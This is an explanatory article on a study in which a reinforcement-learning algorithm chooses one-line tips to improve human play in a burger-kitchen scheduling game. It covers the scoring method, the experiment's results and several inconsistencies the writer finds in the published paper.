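# Osbert Bastani and colleagues on improving human decisions with tips from reinforcement learning

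## The study and its kitchen game

In many jobs, workers make a series of decisions, each of which changes the situation for the next. Researchers call this sequential decision making. In *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2025) asked whether a machine can find the short piece of advice that would most help a person doing such work. Their algorithm compares records of what people did with what a trained AI system would have done, and turns the most valuable difference into a one-line tip. They tested the tips on several thousand online workers, who ran a virtual burger kitchen in a game.

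Osbert Bastani is a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania. Hamsa Bastani studies operations and decisions at the Wharton School, the university's business school. Park Sinchaisri was also at Wharton when the first results came out and has since moved to the Haas School of Business at Berkeley. They settled the dishes and the screen layout in pilot studies in late 2019 and early 2020, according to *Online Appendix for Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*. They then preregistered the main study, putting their hypotheses and planned analysis on record beforehand, and began collecting data in summer 2020. Their working paper, *Learning Best Practices*, followed in March 2021. *Management Science* published the finished article, *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, 2026), online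 in May 2025 and in print in January 2026.

### Why experience is a slow teacher

The paper's main example comes from hospitals. Song and colleagues found in 2017 that experienced physicians order laboratory tests early in a patient's visit so that nobody has to wait for the results later. The rule can be stated in one sentence, but a new doctor can take a long time to discover it. If the doctor orders the tests late, the delay shows up well after that decision. By then the doctor has made many other decisions that could also explain the delay, as could a crowded hospital, so the cause is hard to identify even in hindsight.

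Doctors can also learn the rule from faster colleagues, as Song and colleagues observed, because it is easy to pass on once somebody knows it. A physician in a rural hospital or a driver who finds work through an app may have no such colleague. These people have to rediscover what others in their trade already know, and in the meantime they do the job less well than they could. Ramdas and colleagues found in 2017, for example, that operations take about a third longer when surgeons first use a new device.

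Earlier research on machine advice mostly dealt with one-shot decisions, where the current choice has no bearing on later ones. Bastani and colleagues give the examples of granting bail and spotting fake reviews. For such decisions, showing the person the machine's prediction is often enough. Sequential work is harder to advise on, because a worker may follow a good tip perfectly, arrive in a situation that their old habits never led to, and handle it badly. They therefore set two conditions for a useful tip. It has to point to something that would improve the outcome, and people have to be able to understand it, act on it and rearrange the rest of their work around it. An algorithm can estimate from data whether a tip meets the first condition, but the study needed an experiment to test the second because it depends on how people respond.

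### Policy, reward and trace data

A policy is a rule, explicit or not, that says which action to take in each situation. The doctor who orders tests late has a policy too, even if the doctor could not put it into words. To compare policies one needs a measure of success, and this is the reward: a number that each step of the task earns. What counts is the total over the whole task. If the task lasts *T* steps and step *t* earns the reward *r*ₜ, then the value of a policy π is

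*J*(π) = E[*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*_T],

where E stands for the expected value, since chance can play a part in what people do and in what happens next. The optimal policy is the one with the highest *J*. It may well accept a poor reward now for the sake of better ones later, and this is the kind of trade that people find hard to judge.

In reinforcement learning, a computer program improves its policy through trial and error. It acts, collects rewards, and shifts toward the actions that led to higher total rewards. By 2016 such programs had matched or surpassed humans at some difficult tasks, including the board game Go. But what they learn is usually stored in a neural network as a large set of numbers that no worker could use as advice.

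The other input is trace data, the recorded sequence of situations that people faced and actions that they took. Many workplaces already have a lot of it. Hospitals log nearly every action a physician takes in electronic medical records, and delivery and ride-hailing platforms record every movement of a driver. These logs contain what thousands of workers have learned about their jobs and the mistakes they keep making, but they are too long and noisy for anyone to read. Bastani and colleagues' algorithm uses the trained policy as a standard of good play, compares it with people's habits in the trace data, and looks for the difference that matters most.

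### The rules of the kitchen

Bastani and colleagues wanted a task whose best solution a person could work out with enough thought but would not see immediately. They also wanted to know the optimal policy themselves, so that they could measure how far each player fell short of it. They chose job shop scheduling, an old problem from operations research in which a planner assigns jobs to machines and some jobs cannot start until others have finished. They presented it as a kitchen game inspired by the video game *Overcooked*.

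The player manages a kitchen of virtual workers and tries to finish four burgers in as few time steps, shown on screen as "ticks", as possible. Each burger has to be chopped, cooked and plated, in that order, which makes twelve tasks in all. A full kitchen has a chef, a sous-chef and a server. At each step the player can drag ready tasks onto free workers or leave a worker idle, and then clicks a button to advance the clock. An assignment is final, and the worker stays busy until the task is done.

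The workers differ a great deal in speed. Bastani and colleagues give these times, in steps:

| Worker | Chopping the meat | Cooking the burger | Plating the burger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chef | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Sous-chef | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Server | 3 | 12 | 1 |

Players never saw this table. Bastani and colleagues explain in the working paper that the screen showed only the median time for each task, and the true time appeared once the player had assigned the task to a worker. The medians of the three workers' times are 2, 8 and 2, which are also the sous-chef's times. Players therefore couldn't tell from the medians that the chef cooks twice as fast as the median or that the server takes 50% longer. They had to learn this by assigning tasks, but the times never vary, so one trial of each pairing of worker and task is enough.

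In the terms of the previous section, a situation in the kitchen consists of which tasks are done, who is working on what, and how many steps each worker still needs. An action is an assignment of ready tasks to free workers. The reward is −1 for every step until the last burger is out, so a player who finishes in 25 steps gets a total of −25, and a player who finishes sooner gets a higher total.

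The game involves no luck, unlike the hospital, where crowding and other outside events help hide the effect of a decision. The game is difficult because there are many combinations and players need to look ahead. Bastani and colleagues chose a game without luck so that beginners could learn a good strategy within a few rounds. They expect their findings to carry over to less predictable work, which would take more experience to learn. They compare the game to a clinic where nurse practitioners take over some of the physicians' tasks when many patients arrive, and to a manager planning a team's work for the day.

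Before the real game, players read instructions, answered questions to check their understanding, and practised with three identical chefs and a different dish. *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, 2021) reproduces the instructions. Players read that they had 50 steps to serve the four burgers, and that most people finish in 26 and the best in 20. Each player got a small fixed payment, plus a bonus for every round that beat certain times, with the largest bonus for a perfect score.

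The study had two versions. In the normal configuration, people played three rounds with a fully staffed kitchen. In the disrupted configuration, they played two rounds with the full staff, then the chef went on vacation and they played four more with only the sous-chef and the server. Bastani and colleagues report that in the first groups of players, who got no tips, 61% of those in the normal configuration and 71% of those in the disrupted one found the game difficult.

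### Two kitchens, two strategies

With a full staff, the optimal policy finishes in 20 steps. All three workers start by chopping. The sous-chef then cooks the second burger, and the chef cooks the other three. The server never cooks but plates three burgers, and the sous-chef plates the other one. The chef never plates because plating takes the chef 6 steps, long enough to cook a burger and a half, while the server does it in 1.

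The less obvious part is that the server should stay idle when the third burger is ready to cook, although an eager manager would hand it over. The server would need 12 steps to cook it. Even if the chef has only just started another burger, the chef will be free in 4 steps and can cook the waiting one in 4 more, for a total of 8. Giving the burger to the server also leaves the kitchen without its fastest plater for those 12 steps. Players in the full kitchen had good reason to conclude that the server should not cook, and the instruction to play to their workers' strengths supported that conclusion.

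Then the chef leaves. The sous-chef is now the faster of the two remaining cooks, and a player who sticks to the old lesson will give all four burgers to the sous-chef. Cooking them takes 4 × 8 = 32 steps, not counting chopping or plating. If each worker cooks two burgers instead, the sous-chef spends 16 steps and the server 24, and because they work at the same time, the cooking finishes in 24 steps. So the server should cook too, despite being slower.

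People do not readily see this. The researchers asked players in the normal configuration, who had never lost their chef, to imagine losing the chef and choose the most helpful tip for that case. They most often chose the tip that the server shouldn't cook. The researchers did tell players in the disrupted configuration that the best strategy had changed, but those players still had to give up a habit that had served them well two rounds earlier.

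Bastani and colleagues report that the optimal plan for the understaffed kitchen takes 34 steps. Both workers begin by chopping. The sous-chef then chops again, although a burger is ready to cook, and ends up chopping three of the four. The server chops one and cooks two in a row before plating any. Each worker plates two burgers, even though the sous-chef is the slower plater, and the second burger cooked waits until the third and fourth are done cooking. Neither worker is ever idle. Almost all of these moves go against what players learned in the full kitchen.

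Cooking times alone don't determine whether the server should take one burger or two, because if the sous-chef cooks three and the server one, the longer of their cooking times is again 24 steps. Taken literally, the printed times and rules even allow a 27-step schedule, in which the sous-chef chops one burger and cooks three while the server chops three, cooks one and does all the plating. The published description must therefore leave out some rule or delay in the game. Players' scores do fit the reported optimum. The instructions gave 38 steps as the usual result in the understaffed kitchen and 34 as the best. The 172 people who first played the disrupted configuration, without tips, averaged 38.75 steps in their first round without the chef and 37.96 in their fourth.

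## How the algorithm chooses a tip

Bastani and colleagues write a tip as a rule with a condition ψ and an action *a*. If ψ holds, the person takes action *a*; otherwise they do what they would have done without the tip. In the kitchen, ψ might be "the second burger is ready to cook and the server is free", and *a* would be handing that burger to the server.

Let π_H stand for the person's own policy and ρ for the tip. The combined policy of someone who has adopted the tip is π_H ⊕ ρ. It takes action *a* wherever ψ holds and matches π_H everywhere else. The best tip is the one that gives this combined policy the highest expected total reward:

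ρ∗ = the tip ρ that maximizes *J*(π_H ⊕ ρ).

The value of a tip therefore depends on who gets it. Even a sound rule has no value to players who already follow it, because it changes none of their decisions.

### Scoring a tip that nobody has seen

The best tip is the one with the highest *J*(π_H ⊕ ρ), but the trace data don't give this value directly because they come from people who never saw the tip. Someone who follows it will act differently and may then face situations that the data do not contain. Testing every candidate in an experiment would cost far too much. Assuming that people with the tip would play exactly like those in the data would give every tip the same predicted reward, leaving no basis for choosing one.

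The algorithm starts with the Q-value, *Q*∗(*s*, *a*), which is the total reward a person can expect after taking action *a* in situation *s* and playing optimally from then on. *V*∗(*s*) is the highest Q-value available in *s*, so it is the value of playing optimally right away. In the kitchen, both values are the number of steps remaining, with a minus sign. At the start of a fully staffed round, *V*∗ is −20. If a player opens with an assignment after which even perfect play needs 24 steps in all, that assignment has a Q-value of −24, and the round will take at least 4 steps more than with optimal play.

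Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, proved that such losses add up to the whole gap between a policy and the optimal one:

*J*(π∗) − *J*(π) = E[ Σₜ ( *V*∗(*s*ₜ) − *Q*∗(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) ) ],

where *s*ₜ and *a*ₜ are the situations and actions of someone who follows π. The proof is short for a game without luck. After action *a*ₜ the player collects the reward *r*ₜ and moves on to the next situation, so *Q*∗(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) = *r*ₜ + *V*∗(*s*ₜ₊₁). Put this into the sum and every *V*∗ except the first cancels against its neighbour. What remains is *V*∗(*s*₁), the optimal total, minus the total that the player actually got. If chance plays a part, the same cancellation works on averages.

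The next step is to apply this lemma twice, once to the person without the tip and once to the person with it, and subtract. The result is exact, but half of it still runs over the situations that a person with the tip would reach, and nobody has data on those. This is where Bastani and colleagues make their main approximation. They assume that the tip barely changes which situations people are in at each step. Both halves can then run over recorded play, and the gain from a tip is roughly

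*J*(π_H ⊕ ρ) − *J*(π_H) ≈ E[ Σₜ ( *Q*∗(*s*ₜ, action with the tip) − *Q*∗(*s*ₜ, action without it) ) ].

The part without the tip is the same for every candidate, so the program can drop it. For *k* recorded games the final score is

score(ρ) = (1/*k*) Σᵢ Σₜ *Q*∗(*s*ᵢₜ, *a*ᵢₜ ⊕ ρ),

where *a*ᵢₜ ⊕ ρ means the tip's action if the tip applies and the player's recorded action if it does not. In practice the program goes through the recorded decisions, swaps in the tip's action wherever the tip applies, looks up the Q-values and adds them up. It repeats this for every candidate and keeps the tip with the highest score.

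### Repairing a policy instead of replacing it

The 2018 paper had a different purpose, which was to make what a neural network learns easier to check for safety. Neural networks can play well but are very hard to check, so Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama copied what a network had learned into a decision tree, a flowchart of questions that ends in an action. Their method, VIPER, first records what the network does in each situation and trains a tree on these records. The tree then plays some games. VIPER looks up the network's choice in every situation the tree reached, adds these choices to the data, and trains a new tree. Throughout, it gives more weight to situations where a wrong move could do a lot of harm, which it measures as *V*∗ minus the lowest Q-value there. On the Atari game Pong, VIPER reached a perfect score with a tree of 769 nodes. An older method that copied the network's choices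 without using Q-values needed 7,967 nodes.

The paper also uses a small constructed task to show why the weighting is needed. In this task, one policy disagrees with the optimal policy in a single situation and earns nothing, while another disagrees almost everywhere and earns nearly the maximum. Counting disagreements would therefore rank the worse policy higher.

A VIPER tree has to cover every situation because it replaces the network. A computer can check a tree with hundreds of nodes, but people cannot work through one in their heads, as *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out. A tip can be short because it only corrects the policy a person already has. But VIPER's way of handling new situations doesn't work for tips. If a tree leads to situations missing from the data, the program can play more games with that tree and record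 them. To do the same for tips, researchers would have to recruit new players for every candidate.

### Large mistakes and frequent ones

To test whether the Q-values were worth using, Bastani and colleagues also built a simpler algorithm that chooses the baseline tip. It uses the same kind of score, but with a count instead of the Q-value. In the 2021 working paper, they define the count as log(1 + *n*), where *n* is the number of times that the optimal policy took the action when the condition held. They must have meant this version, because the formula in the journal leaves the tip out and would give every tip the same score.

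An invented example makes the difference plain. A player finishes a fully staffed round in 26 steps, six more than necessary, because of three bad decisions:

| When | Q-value of the player's choice | Q-value of the better choice | Steps lost | Tip that corrects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | −24 | −20 | 4 | A |
| After 13 steps | −12 | −11 | 1 | B |
| After 20 steps | −6 | −5 | 1 | B |

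Tip A raises the Q-value score by 4 and tip B raises it by 2, so the algorithm would choose A. Suppose the optimal policy makes each of the three better choices nine times in its recorded games and never makes the player's own choices. Every corrected decision then adds log 10 to the count, no matter how many steps it saves. Tip B corrects two decisions and tip A corrects one, so the baseline algorithm would choose B.

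The score predicts a finish in 22 steps with tip A and 24 with tip B, because it keeps the rest of the game as recorded. In reality, a better first step would change the rest of the game, so the two later mistakes might never come up, or the player might make worse ones.

### From the formula to the kitchen

The kitchen has too many possible situations to calculate the Q-values exactly. Bastani and colleagues therefore trained a neural network with 50 hidden units to play the game. Its inputs were the available tasks, the status of each worker and the current step. They used 10,000 updates of a policy gradient method, which repeatedly adjusts the network's parameters to increase the total reward. They then fitted a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to estimate the Q-values.

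According to the working paper, the forest learned from games played by the expert policy. This is a weakness in the method, because comparing tips requires good estimates of how much people's bad moves hurt their results. An expert's games contain few bad moves, so the forest has to extrapolate for many of the ones people make.

The researchers also had to simplify the candidate tips. A single action can assign up to three tasks at once, and with twelve tasks there can be as many as 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 ways to do this. Rules that detailed would make poor advice, so the researchers limited each rule to one task and one worker, such as having the chef cook the first burger. Players still found these rules too complicated to absorb, so the program merges all rules that give the same worker the same type of task, counts the burgers they mention, and adds up their scores. For example, two rules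 that give the server two different burgers to cook become "Server should cook twice". In pilot studies, players could not use several such tips together, so each player in the main study saw one at a time.

The recorded play came from the final round of the players who got no tips. The researchers used only the weakest quarter of these players, whom they most wanted to help, but they got the same winning tips when they used the weakest half or everyone. The program dropped rules that applied in under 10% of the recorded situations, because there was too little data to estimate their value reliably. It also dropped rules that contradicted the trained network more than 50% of the time, because frequent bad advice could confuse players or make them lose trust.

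These are the top three tips from each algorithm:

| Kitchen | Rank | Algorithm with Q-values | Baseline algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully staffed | 1 | Chef should never plate | Chef should chop once |
| | 2 | Server plates three times | Server should plate three times |
| | 3 | Server should skip chopping once | Sous-chef should plate twice |
| Understaffed | 1 | Server should cook twice | Sous-chef should plate twice |
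| | 2 | Sous-chef should plate once | Sous-chef should chop three times |
| | 3 | Server should chop once | Server should cook twice |

Bastani and colleagues expect "Chef should never plate" to save 2.43 steps and "Server should cook twice" to save 2.32. In another appendix of the article, they expect savings of 3.6 and 4.4 steps for the weakest quarter of players, and 2.1 and 1.8 for all players. It is unclear which players the first pair of figures describes. They also don't explain how the merging step produces the "never" in the winning tip for the full kitchen, since merging rules that assign a task can produce "once" or "twice" but not "never".

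### Weak points

The derivation assumes that a tip barely changes which situations people reach, which is hard to take literally. If the server spends 24 steps cooking two burgers, nearly everything that follows differs from a round in which the server never cooks. Bastani and colleagues report seeing no substantial shift in practice. But in the understaffed kitchen, players given the baseline tip did worse than players given no tip, even though the tip is part of the optimal policy. In an earlier version of the article, Bastani and colleagues attributed this mostly to the tip dealing with late and unimportant moves. In the journal version, they add that a tip takes players into unfamiliar situations, where they must also learn to act well. If so, changing the situations players reached, which the derivation leaves out, had a larger effect for this tip than the one the derivation counts.

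The score can still be accurate when the situations people face change a lot, as long as people who use the tip lose about as many steps to mistakes in the new situations as they would have lost in the old ones. That seems plausible for a tip that makes the rest of the game simpler, but doubtful for one that leads into a part of the game nobody has practiced. The score does not show which case applies.

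The filters can also let through a tip that is not part of the optimal policy, although Bastani and colleagues say in the online appendix that the algorithm's tips necessarily are. Both winning tips are part of it, but the runner-up for the understaffed kitchen, "Sous-chef should plate once", is wrong because the optimal policy has each worker plate two burgers. The merging step may be the cause. If a filter removed the rule for one of the sous-chef's two burgers, the merging step would count only the other and produce a wrong total from correct advice about a single burger.

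The researchers also say that the winning tips stay the same if the 50% threshold becomes 30% or 70%. The table meant to support this lists "Leave some idle" and "Server cooks once", which are the human tips. Players chose those by vote, so changing the threshold could not have affected them. This looks like a copying mistake. The claim may well be true, but the table doesn't support it.

### When people follow only some of the advice

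Bastani and colleagues also score each tip as if everyone who gets it adopts it, though they know that many people don't. They argue that adoption is hard to predict before anyone has seen the tip, so they look for the tip that would help most if people adopted it. Accounting for adoption rates can change the ranking. In the invented example, suppose that one player in four would adopt tip A and three in four would adopt tip B. Tip A then saves 4 × ¼ = 1 step per player on average and tip B saves 2 × ¾ = 1.5, so B is the better tip to give.

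More can go wrong if a person follows advice at some moments and not at others. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, count the tips study among the works that assume perfect adherence. In their own model a person follows the recommendation with probability θ at each decision and otherwise falls back on old habits:

π_eff = θ π_alg + (1 − θ) π_base.

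Here π_alg is the recommended policy, π_base is what the person did before, and π_eff is what actually happens. One of Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's examples fits a doctor who is advised to use a new treatment. The treatment is slightly better than current practice if the doctor also follows the advice on the next decision, but the doctor's usual choice there leads to a bad result. With one choice of numbers, current practice is worth 0.50 and the advice is worth 0.55 if followed perfectly. Following it about half the time yields roughly 0.27, and anything below 95% adherence is worse than no advice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that for every adherence level θ strictly between 0 and 1, there are tasks where the loss is arbitrarily large. Low adherence is fairly common. In a field experiment they cite, merchants overrode a data-driven tool 71% of the time, which reduced profitability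 by almost 6%.

They include θ in the optimization and look for the recommendation that works best for someone who follows it only that often. This recommendation can never do worse than current practice, because current practice is one of the options. They also show that finding it reduces to an ordinary optimal policy problem.

A tip algorithm could borrow this idea and estimate θ from a small trial of the leading candidates. A fixed probability of obeying would still be a crude model, because it leaves out the different ways people use tips. Lee and Sinchaisri studied why players of a similar kitchen game do not adopt tips. Some players treated a tip as a rule and others as a general direction, while others tried it out or ignored it at first. Even players who rejected a tip could benefit, because it gave them a reference point for making sense of the task.

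### What another workplace would need

The method was easier to apply to the kitchen because the researchers had a complete simulation in which the network could train freely. Most hospitals have no such simulation. Bastani and colleagues suggest that where nobody knows the optimal policy, the records of experienced or high-performing workers can help to find a good one. Tips from such records would probably pass on much of what the best workers already do. The records would also have to include what people knew when they acted. If they leave out a doctor's reason for delaying a test, for example, the program may count a good decision as a mistake.

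For each new job, someone would also have to decide which features of a situation a rule may mention, how to merge rules, and which rules to throw out. Bastani and colleagues used pilot studies to settle these questions for the kitchen. They advise making tips as informative as possible, provided a worker can still understand them in a reasonable time. Someone who has to decide quickly needs a very short tip, while someone with more time could use the original if-then rules.

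Bastani and colleagues do not expect their method to work best in every setting. If early choices hardly affect later ones, the baseline algorithm may do well enough. If the optimal policy is too complicated for people to work out even with a tip, they may do better with a simpler strategy they understand.

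## What the tips did to players' performance

Bastani and colleagues ran the study in two phases. In phase one, 183 people finished the normal configuration and 172 finished the disrupted one, all without tips. Their games provided the trace data for both algorithms. After the last round, each player chose the tip they thought would most help future players from a list of 13 or 14. The list always included the algorithm's top tip, and the tip with the most votes became the human tip.

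In phase two, Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned new players to one of the two configurations and to one of four groups. One group, the control group, got no tip, and the others got the algorithm tip, the human tip or the baseline tip. Players did not learn where their tip came from. In all, 1,317 people completed the normal configuration, or about 330 per group, and 1,011 completed the disrupted one, with 244 to 271 per group. These are the six tips:

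| Kitchen | Algorithm tip | Human tip | Baseline tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully staffed | Chef should never plate | Strategically leave some workers idle | Chef should chop once |
| Understaffed | Server should cook twice | Server should cook once | Sous-chef should plate twice |

Each human tip won with only 28% of the votes. In the understaffed kitchen, the winning tip got 49 votes, while "Server should never cook", which is even further from the optimal policy than the winner, got 41. Asking only the best players would not have changed the result, because the top 5%, 10% and 25% of players favoured the same tips as everyone else.

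In the disrupted configuration, all four groups, including the control group, saw the tip "Chef should never plate" during the first two rounds. Bastani and colleagues wanted everyone to learn the full kitchen quickly and in the same way. Once the chef left, each group saw its own tip in all four remaining rounds.

Players earned 10 cents per round plus a bonus for finishing in few steps. In the normal configuration of phase two, the bonus was $1.25 for a perfect round of 20 steps, $0.60 for 21 or 22 steps, and $0.25 for 23 to 26. In the disrupted configuration, where the kitchen was understaffed, it was $0.75 for 34 steps, $0.35 for 35 or 36, and $0.15 for 37 or 38. Total pay averaged $1.63 for a median of 21 minutes in the normal configuration and $1.81 for a median of 27 minutes in the disrupted one.

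The analysis leaves out many people who started phase two. According to Bastani and colleagues, 2,025 people started the normal configuration and 1,965 the disrupted one, so the analysis covers 65% and 51% of them, compared with 92% and 86% in phase one. The preregistered rules excluded people who failed an attention check, ignored the instructions, took part twice or did not finish a round within 45 steps.

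The 45-step rule is a problem because it removes people for playing badly after they have seen a tip. If a tip confused some players into needing more than 45 steps, the rule would exclude their scores and the tip would look better than it was. The four groups in the disrupted configuration ended up similar in size, which makes a large distortion of this kind unlikely but doesn't show that the same kinds of people were removed from each group.

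### Scores in the final round

The preregistered hypotheses were that the algorithm tip would beat no tip, the human tip and the baseline tip in both configurations. This made six comparisons of final-round scores, and the algorithm tip won all six. These are the averages that Bastani and colleagues gave in the working paper, along with how much of the control group's gap to the optimum each tip closed:

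| Group | Normal: steps (optimum 20) | Gap closed | Disrupted: steps (optimum 34) | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tip | 23.86 | – | 37.92 | – |
| Algorithm tip | 22.54 | 34% | 37.05 | 22% |
| Human tip | 23.73 | 3% | 37.53 | 10% |
| Baseline tip | 23.82 | 1% | 38.40 | −12% |

The algorithm tip saved 1.32 steps in the full kitchen and 0.87 in the understaffed one. The published test statistics imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly 0.7 to 1.9 steps and 0.5 to 1.3 steps. Bastani and colleagues report that the results remain highly significant after a correction for running several tests. Most do, but the advantage over the human tip in the disrupted configuration only just passes, with a p-value of 0.0061 against a corrected threshold of 0.0083 for six tests.

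The averages in the journal's online appendix are slightly different and show a smaller advantage for the algorithm tip. In the normal configuration, players averaged 22.99 steps with the tip and 23.86 without one. In the disrupted configuration, they averaged 37.14 with it and 37.82 without. By these figures, the tip saved 0.87 and 0.68 steps and closed 23% and 18% of the gap. Players given the human tip in the normal configuration averaged 24.06 steps, slightly worse than those given no tip, although Bastani and colleagues describe the human tips in the article as consistently helpful. They do not explain why the averages differ, and the article's main text still uses the working paper's test statistics.

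Even the larger gains fall well short of what the algorithm predicted. It predicted savings of 2.43 and 2.32 steps if everyone adopted the tips, and players achieved 54% and 38% of those savings. They achieved 63% and 48% of the separate predictions for all players, which were 2.1 and 1.8 steps. Some shortfall was to be expected, since many players did not follow the tip.

Scores from different samples are a poor guide to what a tip does. In phase one, people playing the same full kitchen without tips averaged 25.02 steps in their second round in the normal configuration and 22.87 in the disrupted one. That difference is larger than any effect of a tip in the experiment. The four phase-two groups that saw "Chef should never plate" at the start of the disrupted configuration averaged between 22.38 and 23.08 in the second round, about the same as the phase-one players who had no tip in that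 configuration. This doesn't refute the randomized result, but it is a reason to be careful about how much the tip would help other people.

### How many players reached the optimum

In the full kitchen, 35% of players given the algorithm's tip played a perfect final round, compared with 24% of those without a tip and at most 29% in any other group. The difference was much larger in the understaffed kitchen, where Bastani and colleagues report that 18.79% of the algorithm group played perfectly, compared with 1.14% of the human-tip group, 0.99% of the baseline group and 0.51% of the control group.

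These percentages do not fit the paper's group sizes. In a control group of 244, one player is 0.41% and two are 0.82%, so a share of 0.51% is impossible. Bastani and colleagues probably calculated the shares on a slightly different set of players. The mismatch is unlikely to matter much because the difference between the percentages is so large.

Almost the entire gain in the understaffed kitchen came from the players who mastered the new strategy and finished in the optimal 34 steps. They made up 18.79% of the algorithm group, which averaged 37.05 steps overall, so the rest of the group averaged about 37.8. Players without a tip who missed the optimum averaged 37.9. This comparison probably understates the tip's effect a little, because the players who reached 34 steps were likely among the most capable, and removing them leaves a weaker group. In the full kitchen, the same calculation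 gives 23.9 steps for players with the tip who missed the optimum and 25.1 for those without it, so there the tip seems to have helped players who fell short of a perfect score as well.

Bastani and colleagues report averages for whole groups, so it is unclear whether the weakest players, whom they most wanted to help, gained the most. That is doubtful in the understaffed kitchen, because the gain was concentrated among perfect scores.

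### How many rounds the tip was worth

Players in every group tended to improve with practice, so one can also ask how much practice a tip replaces. Bastani and colleagues write that players without a tip needed four rounds in the understaffed kitchen to reach the level that players with the algorithm tip had in their first. They conclude that the tip sped up learning by up to three rounds. The averages in Bastani and colleagues' appendix do not support this:

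| Round without the chef | No tip | Algorithm tip | Human tip | Baseline tip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 38.73 | 38.19 | 38.26 | 38.74 |
| Second | 38.21 | 37.77 | 37.85 | 38.38 |
| Third | 38.17 | 37.25 | 37.62 | 38.42 |
| Fourth | 37.82 | 37.14 | 37.62 | 38.37 |

Players with the algorithm tip averaged 38.19 in their first round. The control group nearly matched that in its second round, at 38.21, and passed it in its third. Players with the tip averaged 37.77 in their second round, which the control group almost reached in its fourth. The tip therefore put players between one and two rounds ahead at first and about two rounds ahead later. The lead may have grown after that, but it can't be measured because the control group never got down to 37.25 before the game ended.

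Bastani and colleagues report that, in the full kitchen, players with the tip were at least one round ahead of the control group. This holds from the second round on, when players with the tip averaged 23.29 steps, fewer than the control group's 23.86 in the final round. It does not hold for the first round, when players with the tip averaged 25.04 steps, more than the control group's 24.46 in the second round.

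The human tip was almost as good as the algorithm tip in the first two rounds without the chef. After that, the human-tip group stopped improving at 37.62, while the algorithm-tip group improved further, to 37.14.

### Why the other tips did worse

The tip "Strategically leave some workers idle" is good advice for the full kitchen, but it leaves out which worker should wait and when. Players could not learn these details from the tip, and those who already knew them did not need it.

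The human tip, "Server should cook once", is specific but wrong. It improves on players' old rule that the server never cooks, which probably explains the good start. But according to Bastani and colleagues, the server must cook two burgers for perfect play, so anyone who obeyed the tip could not finish in 34 steps. This is hard to check by calculation because the published rules of the game are incomplete, but the results support it. Hardly anyone reached 34 steps in the groups where players usually had the server cook one burger.

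Players given the baseline tip for the understaffed kitchen, "Sous-chef should plate twice", took about half a step more to finish than players given no tip. None of the six planned tests covers this difference, because they all compared the algorithm tip with something else. The baseline tip applies late in the round and does not address the bottleneck, which Bastani and colleagues identify as cooking.

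The tip could also directly harm a player who has not changed who cooks. Cooking three burgers keeps the sous-chef, the kitchen's faster cook, busy for 24 steps. Plating two then takes the sous-chef 4 more steps, while the server could plate both in 2. Having the sous-chef plate makes sense mainly when the server is cooking, but the tip does not mention having the server cook.

Timing alone cannot explain why the baseline tips failed. "Chef should chop once" applies to the start of the round, earlier than anything in "Chef should never plate", yet it brought almost no gain. Players who followed it could still make the serious mistake in the full kitchen, which is to have the best cook spend 6 steps plating.

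### Who followed the tips

Bastani and colleagues counted a player as compliant in a round if the player acted consistently with the displayed tip. Compliance rose over the rounds for all the tips. For "Server should cook twice", it more than doubled between the first and fourth rounds without the chef, but it stayed well below compliance with "Server should cook once". Bastani and colleagues attribute this gap to intuition, because players had just learned that the server is a terrible cook, and giving the server one burger to cook departs less from that lesson than giving two.

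Bastani and colleagues conclude that players follow tips only once they believe in them. This would explain why players followed the tips more over time. A simpler explanation also fits, which is that players wanted to follow the tip from the start but needed a few rounds to work out how.

Players can comply with a tip without being influenced by it. Players without a tip gave the server exactly one burger about as often as players who had the human tip. Most of those who complied with it would therefore have done the same anyway, and a tip that doesn't change what people do cannot improve their scores. In the full kitchen, the measure for the human tip was also very lenient, since players counted as following "Strategically leave some workers idle" if they passed up a possible assignment even once, for any reason. Bastani and colleagues argue that players who were paid for speed would be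 unlikely to do this without a plan.

### Did players learn more than the tip?

Bastani and colleagues also measured cross-compliance, or how often players acted consistently with rules they had not been shown. In the understaffed kitchen, these rules were the other groups' tips and "Server should chop once", a part of the optimal policy that no group saw.

Players given no tip and players given the human tip both followed the human tip at a high rate, but not the other tips. Players given the baseline tip followed it but did not pick up the rest of the optimal policy. Players given the algorithm tip often had the sous-chef plate twice and the server chop once, although nobody had suggested either. They were also the only group that followed "Server should cook once" less and less over time. Bastani and colleagues think these players learned more of the optimal policy by combining the tip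 with their own experience.

This reading holds only if the other rules do not already follow from the tip. In their 2021 preprint, Bastani and colleagues compared cross-compliance with that of the control group on the explicit assumption that the rules do not overlap. The corresponding passage in the journal article omits this assumption, which matters because the rules for the understaffed kitchen overlap a good deal.

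The clearest case is the human tip "Server should cook once". The algorithm tip has the server cook two burgers, so players who start following it stop following the human tip. The decline therefore shows only that more players followed the tip they were given.

"Server should chop once" is less clear-cut, but we can trace what happens using the printed times. Both workers first chop one burger each. Suppose the server then starts to cook, which takes 12 steps. Two burgers are still unchopped, and even if the sous-chef cooks the other chopped burger first, the sous-chef finishes before the server and has nothing left to cook. The sous-chef therefore has to chop at least one more. If the sous-chef chops both, the server has chopped exactly once, even though the player never thought about chopping. If the server doesn't cook early, the sous-chef can go straight to the stove and leave the server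 to chop the other three.

Plating works similarly. A server who cooks two burgers in a row spends 24 steps at the stove. The sous-chef finishes cooking earlier, finds cooked burgers waiting, and is the only worker free to plate them. Bastani and colleagues note this effect, writing that the tip frees the sous-chef to plate later in the game. The reverse does not hold, because a sous-chef can plate twice no matter who cooked. This asymmetry could explain why players given the algorithm tip ended up following the baseline tip, while players given the baseline tip did not end up following the algorithm tip.

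Obeying the tip makes players much more likely to follow both rules, so cross-compliance would rise along with compliance even if players learned nothing else. The tip doesn't guarantee either rule, because a player can obey it and still have the server chop twice before cooking or let the sous-chef plate three burgers.

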